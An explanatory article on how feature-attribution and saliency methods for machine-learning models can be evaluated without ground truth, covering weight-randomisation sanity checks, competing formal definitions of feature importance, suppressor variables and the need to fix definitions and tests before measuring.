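# What "important" means when testing attribution methods without ground truth

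## Attribution methods and why there is no answer key for them

An attribution method takes a trained machine-learning model and one input, and scores each part of the input for its importance to the model's output. The scored parts, called features, can be single pixels or larger regions in a photograph, and are usually words in a sentence. Engineers use the scores to debug models and to look for signs that a model relies on the wrong information.

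An image classifier is a model that receives a photograph as a long list of pixel values and returns a score for each of several labels. The label with the highest score is its prediction. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the predictions fit a set of labelled photographs. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang and Kim, 2019) introduced a test collection with ten scene classes, including "bedroom" and "bamboo forest". A classifier that uses these labels might return "bedroom" for a picture of a bed under a window. An attribution method then assigns a number to every pixel, and those numbers, drawn over the photograph as a heat map, form a saliency map. If the map highlighted the headboard and pillows but not the carpet, most people would conclude that the model recognised the room by its bed, but it is hard to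 find out whether they are right.

### What the methods compute

The simplest method takes the gradient, which is the slope of the "bedroom" score with respect to each pixel, or how much the score would move if that pixel changed very slightly. Gradient maps of deep networks tend to look like static, so SmoothGrad adds random noise to the photograph many times, computes a map for each noisy copy and averages the maps. Guided Backpropagation sets negative slopes to zero as they pass backwards through the network's units, which produces much cleaner pictures. Grad-CAM is coarser and uses the activation maps of the network's last convolutional layer, which are small grids recording where in the image certain patterns occur. It weights each grid by how strongly the "bedroom" score responds to it and adds the grids up. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio et al., 2026)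 gives typical grid sizes of 7 × 7 or 14 × 14 for a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, so the result is a blurry patch over part of the room.

Integrated Gradients compares the photograph with a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of the features, often a plain black image. It moves from the baseline to the photograph in a straight line and accumulates the gradient on the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

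Here $x_i$ is the value of pixel $i$, $x'_i$ is its value in the baseline, and $S$ is the "bedroom" score. The attributions add up exactly to the photograph's score minus the baseline's.

The general forms of LIME and SHAP don't need gradients. LIME hides random patches of the photograph, records how the score changes, and fits a linear regression whose coefficients are the attributions. SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory. It reveals the features one at a time, measures how much each one changes the score, and averages those changes over the possible orders. TCAV scores concepts instead of pixels. The user supplies example pictures of a concept, such as stripes, and TCAV measures how often the class score rises when the model's internal activations move in the direction those examples define.

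These recipes can disagree without any of them being wrong. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example of a score that is the product of two features, $x_1 x_2$, with both equal to 1. This is like a classifier that answers "bedroom" only when it finds a bed and a pillow together. Integrated Gradients gives each object one half if the baseline contains neither, but gives the bed 0 and the pillow 1 if the baseline already contains the bed. Each answer is correct for its own baseline, even though the model and the photograph are the same.

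Another of their examples compares the gradient with Integrated Gradients. Let the score be $1 - e^{-5x}$, which climbs steeply and then levels off as a feature goes from absent ($x = 0$) to fully present ($x = 1$). At $x = 1$ the slope is about 0.034, so a gradient map shows the feature as nearly irrelevant. Integrated Gradients assigns it 0.993, the full change in the score. Such differences are also common in practice. The survey cites work by Krishna and colleagues, who compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. Anyone using a saliency map therefore has to choose among differing maps, and would like to know which is right.

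### What a model should use and what it does use

Someone who looks at the bedroom map and says "good, it found the bed" may be answering either of two questions. One is about the task: what should a model use to tell bedrooms from bamboo forests? The other is about this particular classifier: what does it use? Beds, pillows and curtains are a sensible reply to the question about the task. The classifier, meanwhile, may go by colour. If nearly every bamboo photograph in its training set is green and nearly every bedroom is beige, colour alone will get most of the answers right. (Both questions divide further once one tries to state them exactly, as Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, show.)

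The task rarely determines what a model should use, so there is no answer key for it. A bed would be evidence of a bedroom, but so might a nightstand or a certain kind of wallpaper, and two careful people asked to outline "the part that makes this a bedroom" would draw different outlines. Testing is easier when the label names an object, and testers have relied heavily on such cases. Annotators draw a box around the object, and the tester compares the attribution map with the box. One version of this "pointing game" checks whether the highest-scoring pixel falls inside the box. Another treats the top-scoring pixels as a region and divides the area where the region and box overlap by the total area they cover.

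The box records where people would look. In the slides for their conference talk on *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (2022), Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar summed up the prevailing practice as "What Looks Good (as Expected) is Correct". The paper illustrates the problem with a photograph of a baseball player and a model that predicts "baseball bat". People expect the map to mark the bat. But a bat often appears together with a hitter and a glove, and a model may learn to predict "baseball bat" from those without using the bat. The correct map for such a model marks the hitter and the glove but not the bat. The pointing game would fail that map and pass an incorrect one that marked the bat.

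The box would be a fair guide if a highly accurate model had to be using the right evidence, but Kim and colleagues reject that assumption because datasets contain accidental regularities, and a model can reach high accuracy by relying on them. The assumption is also a poor one to build into the test, since people use saliency maps largely to catch models that have picked up such regularities. Domeniconi and colleagues describe X-ray images in which every picture with a tumour also has a small cross at the bottom. A model trained on them will learn to rely on the cross, so a map that marks the cross is right, even though a doctor asked to rate it would call it bad.

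The owner of the bedroom classifier can open a file and read every weight, but the weights are only numbers and don't state which parts of an image the model used, such as the bed but not the carpet. Attribution methods are meant to provide that information. Testing one therefore requires getting the answer from somewhere else, and anyone who had the answer would have little use for the method. The same difficulty remains with newer models. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a thesis from November 2026, still describes the question as open. It notes that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers rely on stand-in measures with differing assumptions, and their conclusions can vary from one task or model to another.

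### Plausibility and faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that evaluations should separate two properties they had often conflated. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, or how well it matches what they expect. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the model does. An explanation can have either one without the other. They mention systems where a separate component, trained on explanations written by people, generates a text for each prediction. The text may read very well even though nothing ties it to the computation that led to the prediction.

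Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical explanation system that highlights random content words in a text when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People who work with this system will make better decisions, because they can use the odd highlights to spot wrong answers, and a user study would show that it is useful. Yet none of the highlights accurately describes how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg concluded that tests of faithfulness should not use human ratings of explanations or human-made answer keys, because both bring in people's ideas of what the model ought to do. They also worried that a judge who reads a convincing but unfaithful explanation of a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend may be worse off than a judge with no explanation.

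An annotated box is a human-made answer key, so a match with the box shows only that a map is plausible. The model may have used the object and the method detected that, or the method may tend to highlight large objects with sharp outlines, whatever the model used. If the classifier mistakenly labels a bedroom "bamboo forest" because of striped green wallpaper, a box around the bed doesn't help in judging a map of that prediction, even though it is the prediction an engineer would most want explained.

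Jacovi and Goldberg also argued against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation short enough to read leaves out part of what the model does, so a determined critic will always find an input where it fails. They wanted to measure how faithful an explanation is, perhaps for one kind of task or one neighbourhood of inputs at a time. That is reasonable, but such a measure needs a definition of error. Yang and Kim call a high score for an unimportant feature a false positive attribution, and a low score for an important one a false negative attribution. For the model that relies on the hitter and the glove in the baseball photograph, a map that marks only the bat has a false positive on the bat and false negatives on the hitter and the glove. Counting these errors requires already knowing which features matter to the model.

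### Randomising the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues at Google Brain proposed a test that doesn't require that knowledge. They reasoned that a map that explains a model must at least depend on the model. If we replace the bedroom classifier's weights with random numbers, it keeps its layers and connections but loses everything it learned. If the saliency map of the bedroom photograph still looks the same, the map cannot have shown what the classifier had learned.

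"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" replaced the weights of several networks, including the image classifier Inception v3, with random values, layer by layer from the output end to the input. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially. Maps from Guided Backpropagation hardly changed, even when every layer was random, and neither did those from Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. Both kinds looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in an image without using a trained model. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. In one photograph, the outline of a bird stayed visible through many stages of randomisation, so a viewer judging by eye would have missed that the pattern of positive and negative scores lost its resemblance to the original almost at once.

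Later work has kept the basic idea but found flaws in much of the procedure. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pointed out that some of the failures came from the choice of images. If a picture contains one handwritten digit on an empty background, a map for a random network may well highlight the digit, and so should a map for a trained one, so their similarity is no evidence against the method. They built tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one, each image paired two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backpropagation marked the espresso for the trained network and both halves for the random one. It therefore passed the check, as did the plain gradient, so the check no longer separated two methods that it had seemed to separate sharply.

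In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) proved that random noise gets nearly the best possible score on these checks. The checks reward maps that change when the network's layers are randomized, and two unrelated noise patterns have almost no similarity. Gradient maps of deep networks resemble noise, which partly explains why they scored so well. Binder and colleagues also showed that a network with random upper layers keeps much of its old behaviour. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of carpet, no random layer above them can make the output depend on it, so a faithful map should leave the carpet dark both before and after randomization. They concluded that the checks should not be used to rank methods. When they instead hid parts of the image and watched the output, a test that has its own difficulties, Guided Backpropagation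 did better than the gradient.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) proposed two fixes in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Their "Smooth" version averages each map over noisy copies of the input (they recommend 50) before comparing maps, which reduces the advantage of noisy methods. Their "Efficient" version doesn't compare maps directly. It randomises the whole network and measures how much the map's entropy, a measure of its disorder, rises relative to the original. They tested ten attribution methods on four combinations of network and dataset, and no method consistently did best.

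Researchers still run the check in 2026, but more cautiously. *Playing the network backward* (2026) reports similarity only after full randomisation, and omits the structural similarity index, a standard measure of how alike two images look, because of Binder and colleagues' objections. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) treats the check as a supplementary diagnostic, and its results depend heavily on the choice of measure. After the last three layers of a network were randomised, the maps from one method, SplitLRP, were almost identical to the originals on two measures (about 0.99 and 1.00) but scored only about 0.5 on the structural similarity index.

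Even a well-run check can only expose a method that ignores the model. Sarpong and Commey call the check necessary but not sufficient. In the bedroom example, a map can change completely when the weights change, yet still mark the bed for the trained classifier when that classifier relied on the carpet. To catch that error, a tester needs a photograph in which they already know the bed does not matter, and must say in what sense it does not matter.

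## Several exact meanings of "important", and where they disagree

Statisticians often begin with a null hypothesis, an exact statement of what it would mean for an effect to be absent. A drug trial, for example, starts from the hypothesis that the drug does nothing. Raskutti and colleagues apply the same idea to features with what they call "null importance", an exact statement of what it means for a feature to have zero importance in a chosen sense. Whether a feature has zero importance is easier to settle than how important it is. Two people may never agree on whether the bed accounts for 30% or 60% of a "bedroom" prediction, but they can write down what it would mean for the bed to account for nothing, and then check. However, there are several such statements, and the same bed can satisfy some and fail others.

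### Defining importance by its absence

Let $X_1, \dots, X_p$ be the features, $Y$ the correct label and $f$ the trained model. $X_{-j}$ stands for all the features except $X_j$.

The functional null concerns the model alone. Feature $j$ is globally null if some function $g$ of the other features gives the same output everywhere:

$$f(x) = g(x_{-j}) \quad \text{for all } x$$

A feature $j$ is globally null if one could rewrite the model without it and get the same output on every input, including inputs that never occur in practice. The local version requires this only in some small neighbourhood of one input $x$. Suppose a classifier answers "bamboo forest" whenever a greenness reading exceeds 0.5. For a photograph with a reading of 0.2, small changes in greenness don't change the answer, so greenness is locally null there, even though the classifier uses nothing else. The pointwise version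 requires only that the slope at $x$ be zero, $\partial f(x)/\partial x_j = 0$. For the function $x^2$, the input is pointwise null at $x = 0$ but not locally null, because the slope is non-zero everywhere around that point. A globally null feature is also locally null, and a locally null feature is also pointwise null (for a smooth model), but the converses are false.

The gap between the pointwise and the global null shows up in real saliency maps. Raskutti and colleagues trained a small network to recognize handwritten digits and explained its output on ten images of a zero, the five it rated most likely to be a zero and the five it rated least likely. For the confident predictions, the network's output had levelled off, and the gradient maps were nearly blank. Gradient × Input, which multiplies each slope by the pixel's distance from a baseline, also went blank, but Integrated Gradients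 did not. SHAP produced diffuse maps, while MinSHAP, a variant that takes a feature's smallest contribution instead of its average one, gave a clearer pattern around the digit. Ten images of one digit, without ground truth, can't show which of these maps is best. But the network clearly uses the pixels to identify the digit, so a blank gradient map shows only that almost every pixel is close to null at that point, not that no pixel matters.

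Two other nulls concern the label and involve no model at all. Feature $j$ is marginally null if it carries no information about the label by itself:

$$I(X_j; Y) = 0$$

$I$ is mutual information, the average amount, usually in bits, by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. It is zero exactly when the two are independent. Feature $j$ is conditionally null if it adds nothing for someone who already has all the other features:

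$$I(X_j; Y \mid X_{-j}) = 0$$

The risk null is defined for a class of models rather than a particular trained model. Let $R^*$ be the lowest average error that any model in the class can reach with all the features, and $R^*_{-j}$ the lowest it can reach without feature $j$. The feature is risk-null if $R^*_{-j} = R^*$, so a developer could drop it and retrain without raising the lowest achievable error. Whether the existing model depends on the feature is a separate question. In *xplainfi*, a software package for measuring feature importance, Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026) make a related distinction between three targets: one fitted model, the learning procedure that produced it, and the process that generated the data. Results for a single fitted model may change after retraining on a new sample.

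Finally, feature $j$ is causally null if setting it to one value or another would not change the distribution of the label:

$$P(Y \mid do(X_j = x)) = P(Y \mid do(X_j = x')) \quad \text{for all } x, x'$$

The $do$ means that somebody sets the feature instead of observing its value. The cross on the tumour X-rays predicts the diagnosis, so it is not marginally null, but it is causally null because drawing a cross on a healthy patient's X-ray does not give the patient a tumour. Drawing the cross may well change the output of the model $f$, but causal nullity here concerns the effect on the tumour.

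### When the definitions agree

Raskutti and colleagues prove that the functional and conditional nulls coincide if the features determine the label without noise, no feature can be worked out from the others, and some smoothness and coverage conditions hold. The result applies to the true rule that produces the label, so it doesn't cover a trained model that has learned a different rule.

The risk and conditional nulls agree if the class of models is rich enough to contain the true probabilities and the error measure is minimized only by those probabilities. Accuracy doesn't meet the second condition. If a feature moves the chance of "bedroom" between 70% and 90%, the best guess is "bedroom" either way, so dropping the feature doesn't reduce accuracy even though it carries information. A narrow class of models causes the opposite disagreement. Let $Y = X_1^2$ and $X_2 = X_1^2$. Then $X_2$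 adds no information to $X_1$, so it is conditionally null. But a linear model can't compute $X_1^2$ from $X_1$, so it gets worse without $X_2$, and $X_2$ is not risk-null for linear models.

The marginal and causal nulls agree if somebody assigns the feature at random, as in a clinical trial. Without randomisation, they can disagree, as they do for the X-ray cross. Conditioning on other features can also hide a cause. If $X$ changes $Y$ only through $M$, then $X$ is a cause of $Y$ but adds no information about $Y$ once $M$ is known.

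If feature $j$ is independent of the other features and conditionally null, it is also marginally null. But a marginally null feature is not necessarily conditionally null, even if it is independent of the other features.

Most of these conditions fail for photographs. Neighbouring pixels have nearly the same values, pixel values aren't randomly assigned, and the same pixel position can show a pillow in one picture and wallpaper in the next. A test of one notion of importance therefore doesn't generally justify a claim about another.

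### Three small cases

Three small tasks make the disagreements easy to check by hand. The numbers for these tasks throughout this section are original calculations from the definitions, not results from the cited papers.

In the first task, two features are exact duplicates of the label, $X_1 = X_2 = Y$, where $Y$ is a fair coin toss. Either copy alone determines $Y$, so the other adds no information. Whether a model depends on $X_1$ can differ between models. One could use only $X_1$, another only $X_2$, and a third could average them, and all three would make identical predictions on every input that occurs.

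The second task is exclusive-or. $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent fair coins, and $Y$ is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Either coin alone gives no information about $Y$, but the two together determine it.

The third involves a scene. A classifier has to tell bamboo forests from bedrooms. The greenness of the scene, $S$, is +1 for a forest and −1 for a bedroom, so $S$ is the label. A green suitcase stands in half of the photographs of each kind and adds $D = 2$ to the greenness; in the others $D = 0$. The classifier receives two readings, the total greenness of the picture, $X_1 = S + D$, and the greenness of the suitcase, $X_2 = D$. (*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses the same structure, a signal plus a disturbance in one channel and the disturbance alone in the other.)

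If the classifier sees only $X_1$, it can tell that a reading of −1 is a bedroom and a reading of 3 is a forest, but a reading of 1 could be a forest without a suitcase or a bedroom with one. Half of all photographs give a reading of 1, and the classifier can only guess on those, so its best accuracy is 75%. If it sees only $X_2$, its best accuracy is 50%, because the suitcase is equally common in both scenes. With both readings, it can compute $X_1 - X_2 = S$ and is always right. A perfect classifier must therefore use the suitcase reading $X_2$, even though $X_2$ alone gives no information about the label.

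| Feature | Marginal null | Conditional null | Risk null (best accuracy without the feature) | Global functional null, for a perfect classifier | Causal null |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicates: either copy | Important (1 bit) | Unimportant (0 bits) | Unimportant (100%) | Depends on the classifier | Depends on what produced the label |
| Exclusive-or: either coin | Unimportant (0 bits) | Important (1 bit) | Important (50%) | Important | Unimportant |
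| Scene: total greenness $X_1$ | Important (0.5 bits) | Important (1 bit) | Important (50%) | Important | Unimportant |
| Scene: suitcase reading $X_2$ | Unimportant (0 bits) | Important (0.5 bits) | Important (75%) | Important | Unimportant |

The risk column assumes a class of models that can represent any rule. The causal entries for the scene hold because altering either reading leaves the photographer in the same forest. The causal entry for exclusive-or holds because the definition compares the overall distribution of $Y$, which stays at fifty-fifty whatever value one coin takes. The entry looks odd because flipping either coin always flips the answer. Raskutti and colleagues list the features of a very similar synthetic task as causally important, which fits intuition but not their own definition.

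Their simulations show that common methods differ in the same way. In one dataset, the features came in nearly identical pairs and the response depended on the average of each pair. Integrated Gradients and permutation importance, which shuffles a feature's values and records how much the error grows, both gave these features high scores. The leave-one-out method LOCO, which retrains the model without the feature, gave them very little importance because the retrained model could use the other feature in the pair. These results contradict each other only if the methods are supposed to measure the same thing.

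A similar disagreement occurred on real data. Raskutti and colleagues trained a random forest to distinguish two tumour types in 461 samples, using 300 molecular measurements. Integrated Gradients ranked the protein beta-catenin highly because the predicted probability changed abruptly with its level. Knockoffs, which test the conditional null, found no evidence that beta-catenin added information to the other measurements. Integrated Gradients would therefore have misled a biologist looking for a marker with unique information, even though the calculation was correct.

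### Suppressors and the association rule

The suitcase reading is a suppressor variable, a feature that is independent of the label but helps a model cancel noise in another feature. *cc-Shapley* (2026) explains the effect through colliders, variables that two others both influence. Total greenness is a collider because it depends on both the scene and the suitcase. You can't learn anything about the scene from the suitcase alone, but if you also know that the total is 1, you can tell which scene it is. For example, if the suitcase is there, the room must be a bedroom.

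Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, published in the journal npj Artificial Intelligence, argue that attribution methods should not mark such features as important. They propose a requirement called the statistical association property. Whenever a method gives a feature a score that indicates importance, that feature must be statistically associated with the target:

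$$e_j \text{ indicates importance} \;\Rightarrow\; X_j \not\perp Y$$

Here $e_j$ is the score of feature $j$, and $\not\perp$ means "is not independent of". Under this rule, a method must give every marginally null feature a score of zero. It may also give a score of zero to some associated features, since a model may ignore them.

Their simplest example is $X_1 = Y - X_2$, with $X_2$ independent of $Y$. The best linear model recovers $Y$ exactly by adding the two features with equal weight, even though $X_2$ alone is useless for predicting $Y$. They also describe a disease whose prevalence depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure varies with age, so a good model will use age to correct the reading, and a doctor who sees a high score for age may wrongly conclude that the disease is related to age.

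Most of the popular methods fail this standard. Those that Haufe and colleagues list are the gradient, Integrated Gradients, LIME, Shapley values and two versions of SHAP, layer-wise relevance propagation, counterfactual explanations, partial dependence plots and permutation importance. Much of the evidence comes from *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023), which works out the scores by hand for a task with one informative feature and one suppressor. Let $c$ be the correlation between the noise in the informative feature and the noise in the suppressor, and let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the respective sizes of that noise. The best linear classifier gives the suppressor $c\,s_1/s_2$ times the weight of the informative feature, ignoring the sign. If $c = 0.8$ and $s_1$ is three times $s_2$, the suppressor gets 2.4 times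 the weight, so keeping only the top-scoring feature would keep the suppressor.

A few methods gave the suppressor exactly zero. One of them, Pattern, replaces each weight in a linear model with the covariance between the feature and the model's output. For the scene classifier $X_1 - X_2$, the gradient is 1 for total greenness and −1 for the suitcase, while Pattern gives 1 and 0. The suitcase gets 0 because the classifier's output is $S$, which is unrelated to suitcases. Pattern uses the training data to compute these values, whereas the gradient uses only the model.

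The strongest case for the rule comes from the search for shortcuts, such as the cross on the X-rays. *Feature salience* (2026) points out that a model may use a watermark only to cancel unwanted variation, and that "correcting" such a model could needlessly make it worse. The scene classifier would remain perfect if every suitcase were removed, because $X_1 - X_2$ would still equal $S$, whereas a model that identified tumours by the cross would fail without the crosses. An attribution map can look the same for both models. Haufe and colleagues make the same point about hiring. A model with a large weight on a protected attribute such as sex may be exploiting it or may be removing its influence from another measurement, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

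### The case for reporting whatever the model uses

Someone debugging the scene classifier may object that the classifier reads $X_2$ and its answer changes when $X_2$ changes, so an explanation of the classifier should report that. Jacovi and Goldberg's definition of faithfulness supports this view. So does an axiom that Integrated Gradients satisfies by design: if an input and a baseline differ in only one feature and the model gives them different outputs, that feature must get a non-zero score.

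No attribution method can satisfy both this axiom and the association rule for the scene classifier. Suppose the baseline is a forest without a suitcase, with readings (1, 0), and the input is a bedroom with a suitcase, with readings (1, 2). They differ only in $X_2$, and a perfect classifier must give them different labels. The axiom therefore requires a non-zero score for the suitcase reading, while the association rule requires zero. The comparison is realistic because both pairs of readings are common in the data.

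Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that most attribution methods aim to find the features a model actually uses, but they object that "using a feature" is less clear than it sounds. In their example the model's output is $X_1 + X_2 = Y$, which is independent of $X_2$, so it is unclear in what sense the model bases its decision on $X_2$. The bedroom scene suggests an answer. If someone carries a suitcase into the bedroom, both readings rise by 2 and the output stays the same. If someone edits only the second reading, the output changes. The functional null concerns this second kind of change, where inputs are edited one at a time. The classifier is therefore sensitive to the suitcase reading as an input, but not to the suitcase as an object in the room. People who disagree about whether it "uses the suitcase" may have different changes in mind.

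A similar argument has gone on for years over Shapley values, where it carries the labels "true to the model" and "true to the data". To compute a Shapley value one needs the model's output when only some features are known, and so one has to fill in the rest. The interventional approach fills them in with typical values from the data, regardless of the known features. The observational approach uses only values that fit the known ones. In symbols, with $S$ now standing for the set of known features and $C$ for the others, the two compute

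$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_C)\big] \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

The two versions disagree when one feature duplicates another. Suppose $X_2$ is a copy of $X_1$, the model uses only $X_1$, and both equal 1. The average output is one half, which leaves one half to divide between the two features. The interventional version gives all of it to $X_1$. The observational version gives each copy a quarter, because knowing $X_2$ reveals $X_1$ and hence the output. The interventional result is true to the model, while the observational result is true to the data, where the copies are interchangeable.

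*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen et al., 2020) argued that neither approach is right in general and that the choice should depend on the application. A bank checking whether its loan model reads a forbidden column needs the interventional answer. A biologist looking for genes linked to a disease may care little which of two nearly identical genes the model happened to pick. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the right way to set up Shapley values a source of controversy.

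Lack of access to a model can settle the choice. Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026), in *ExplainerPFN*, estimate Shapley-style scores for models that outsiders can't query, using only a table of inputs and predictions. Different models can make identical predictions and still have different Shapley values, as the duplicates do, so the table can't determine which scores are true to the model. Fonseca and Stoyanovich therefore aim for scores that are true to the data, the only coherent target in this setting.

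Observational Shapley values are "true to the data", but they break the association rule. In the earlier example of the bedroom with a suitcase, the readings are (1, 2) and the classifier $X_1 - X_2$ outputs −1. The interventional version gives the suitcase reading the full −1 and total greenness nothing, because 1 is the average greenness. The observational version splits the −1 equally. Either way, a feature that is independent of the label gets at least half the credit for "bedroom". Haufe and colleagues likewise include both versions of SHAP in their list of failing methods. Observational Shapley values respect the correlations between features, but they also credit a feature for what it adds in combination with others, and a suppressor adds a good deal.

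### The association rule and exclusive-or

Exclusive-or is a problem for the association rule. Each coin is independent of the answer, so the rule forbids a method to mark either as important. A method that followed the rule would have to return a blank map for a model that is always right and needs both coins.

Haufe and colleagues describe the rule as necessary but not sufficient for the usual purposes of explanation, but exclusive-or is a counterexample to its necessity. One of the purposes they list is scientific discovery, which they illustrate with a disease that depends on a complex interaction of several unknown genetic factors. If the interaction were a pure exclusive-or, a method that satisfied the rule could never identify the genes.

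The papers behind the rule acknowledge the problem but mostly set it aside. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023), where the criterion originated, notes that cases can be constructed in which effects cancel and a real relationship leaves no statistical trace, but considers them "rather irrelevant in practice". It is less dismissive about images, where objects of every class may appear in the same places, so that single pixels look alike across classes and the useful information is in the dependencies between them, but it leaves that case to future work. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues likewise put interacting features outside the scope of their analysis, and the 2026 definition applies explicitly to a "univariate feature", one considered by itself.

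Exact cancellation may be rare. If the coins were slightly biased, each would carry a little information about the answer, and the rule would permit a high score. But then whether an indispensable feature may be marked would depend on a tiny bias in the data, which is a strange property for a standard of correctness. The concession about images is also serious, because beds and bamboo can appear almost anywhere in a photograph. The association between one fixed pixel and the label may therefore be weak even when the object covering that pixel determines the prediction. The rule makes more sense for features such as age or blood pressure, which mean the same thing in every row of a table. Even the synthetic benchmark *XAI-TRIS* (2023), which grew out of the same line of work, includes an exclusive-or task and counts the pixels of that task's shapes as important.

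Applying the rule to groups of features would let a method mark the two coins, which together are associated with the answer, but it would also let the suppressor back in, because total greenness and the suitcase reading together are more strongly associated with the label than total greenness alone. A simple fix is hard to find because each coin and the suitcase reading have the same entries in every column of the table above: no information alone, some information in combination, and a perfect classifier that needs them. Accepting the coins and rejecting the suitcase requires some other criterion, such as how the data came about. The coins jointly produce the answer in exclusive-or, while the suitcase only disturbs a measurement of greenness in the scene. Attribution methods that use only a trained model have no access to that difference.

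### What counts as a wrong map

Haufe and colleagues say that no single explanation can serve everyone. They mention a regulator who wants to know whether a protected attribute unduly affects decisions, a physician who wants to rule out features without biological relevance, and a developer who wants to remove inputs the model doesn't need.

If a method gives the suitcase reading a score of zero, a developer who trusts the map and removes that input will see accuracy fall from 100% to 75%, even with the best possible retraining. For the developer, the zero was a false negative. If another method gives the reading a high score, someone who wants to learn what distinguishes forests from bedrooms may wrongly conclude that suitcases are more common in one of them. For that person, the high score was a false positive. The model and the photographs are the same in both cases, so a tester can mark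 either map wrong only after stating which notion of a null input the scores are supposed to follow.

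## Why the definition and the test must be fixed before measuring

Testers need to state which sense of importance they mean before they compute any scores. Someone who sees the attribution maps first will get ideas for a definition from them, and a definition taken from a map will tend to agree with that map. Testers also need to choose the test in advance, because anyone who has seen the results knows which version of the test favours which method.

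### Definitions that a method cannot fail

If a developer defines the important pixels of a photograph as the pixels that Integrated Gradients scores highly, Integrated Gradients will find the important pixels every time, even if it marks the window and the classifier used only the bed. The developer has made the method correct by definition, so its success is not evidence of which pixels the classifier used.

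Milder versions of this are common. Some evaluations measure how closely a method's scores add up to the change in output from the baseline, a property called completeness. Sarpong and Commey point out that methods built to satisfy completeness, such as Integrated Gradients, pass trivially. A method that assigned the entire change to one randomly chosen pixel would also pass.

A popular test called insertion starts from a blurred image, restores pixels in order of their attribution scores, and records how quickly the model's original output returns. In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) say openly that they trained a network to produce maps that do well on this test. At each training step, they picked a random number of pixels, kept that many of the highest-scoring ones, and rewarded the network if the classifier's output stayed close to the original.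 This reward, averaged over all possible numbers of pixels, is the insertion score. Their method then beat its competitors on insertion and deletion scores.

Optimising insertion directly makes sense if insertion is what someone means by importance, and the title states that condition. The high score shows that the training worked, but not that insertion was the right definition. Møller and colleagues also report other measures, including the weight randomisation check, which their method passes. That check is independent of insertion, but it only rules out maps that ignore the model.

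The choice of test can favour a method even if nobody trained on the test. Suppose a model outputs $3x_1 + x_2$, with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 5$. If the tester removes a feature by setting it to zero, removing $x_1$ lowers the output by 3 and removing $x_2$ lowers it by 5, so a method that multiplies each slope by the feature's value ranks $x_2$ first and scores best. If the tester instead adds the same amount of noise to either feature, the output changes three times as much for $x_1$ as for $x_2$, and the plain gradient scores best. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this for linear models, so a tester can know which methods will score best before running the test. Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients and two methods that work by hiding parts of the image get the best deletion scores when the replacement is zero, while the gradient and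 SmoothGrad get them when uniform noise is added.

A definition of "important" can be used to show that an attribution method is wrong only if it comes from something other than the method itself, such as how the tester built the data or how someone will use the attribution map.

### Maps that can be defended whatever they show

Suppose a developer runs a new attribution method on the bedroom classifier. If the map highlights the bed, the developer can write that the method localises objects well, and if it highlights the carpet, that the method has uncovered a shortcut. Both claims are plausible because attribution methods do both. But if the developer would have accepted either map as a success, the map that appeared is no evidence that the method works.

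Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argued that this problem is widespread in the field. Researchers rarely say in advance what outcome would contradict their claims, and attractive pictures make the omission easy to miss. They warned that inspecting visualisations can become a "Rorschach test" that reinforces what a researcher already believes. They also mention that gradient-based methods tend to emphasise edges, which people find striking too, so these maps will look sensible whether or not they reflect the model.

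Their remedy is to strengthen a hypothesis step by step, which they illustrate with neurons that respond to a particular feature, such as curves. The claim "These neurons are the foundation of the network's function" can't be refuted, because nobody has said what "foundation" means. "We should find such neurons" can be refuted but is weak, since their existence shows little about what they do. "Switching them off should lower accuracy" is stronger. The strongest version predicts that accuracy will fall in proportion to how selective the neurons are, and compares this with a rival prediction about patterns spread over many neurons.

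The weakest hypothesis about the bedroom map is that it "shows what the classifier looks at." "The map will mark the bed" can be refuted, but a method that marks any large object would pass. A stronger hypothesis is that if the classifier's output stays the same when someone removes the bed from the room, the map will give the bed no more than its share of the score. A bright bed would then count as a failure. The developer who called the carpet a shortcut could also have made a claim of this kind, by predicting that changing the carpet would change the classifier's answer.

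Few papers meet this standard. In *Position*, a 2026 paper at the leading machine-learning conference ICML, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues used a language model to answer fixed questions about 617 explainability papers from three such conferences. Only 11% of the papers formally defined what their explanations were supposed to achieve, although 56% reported experiments on faithfulness. These figures are approximate, since the language model agreed with human readers on 88% of 25 sampled answers.

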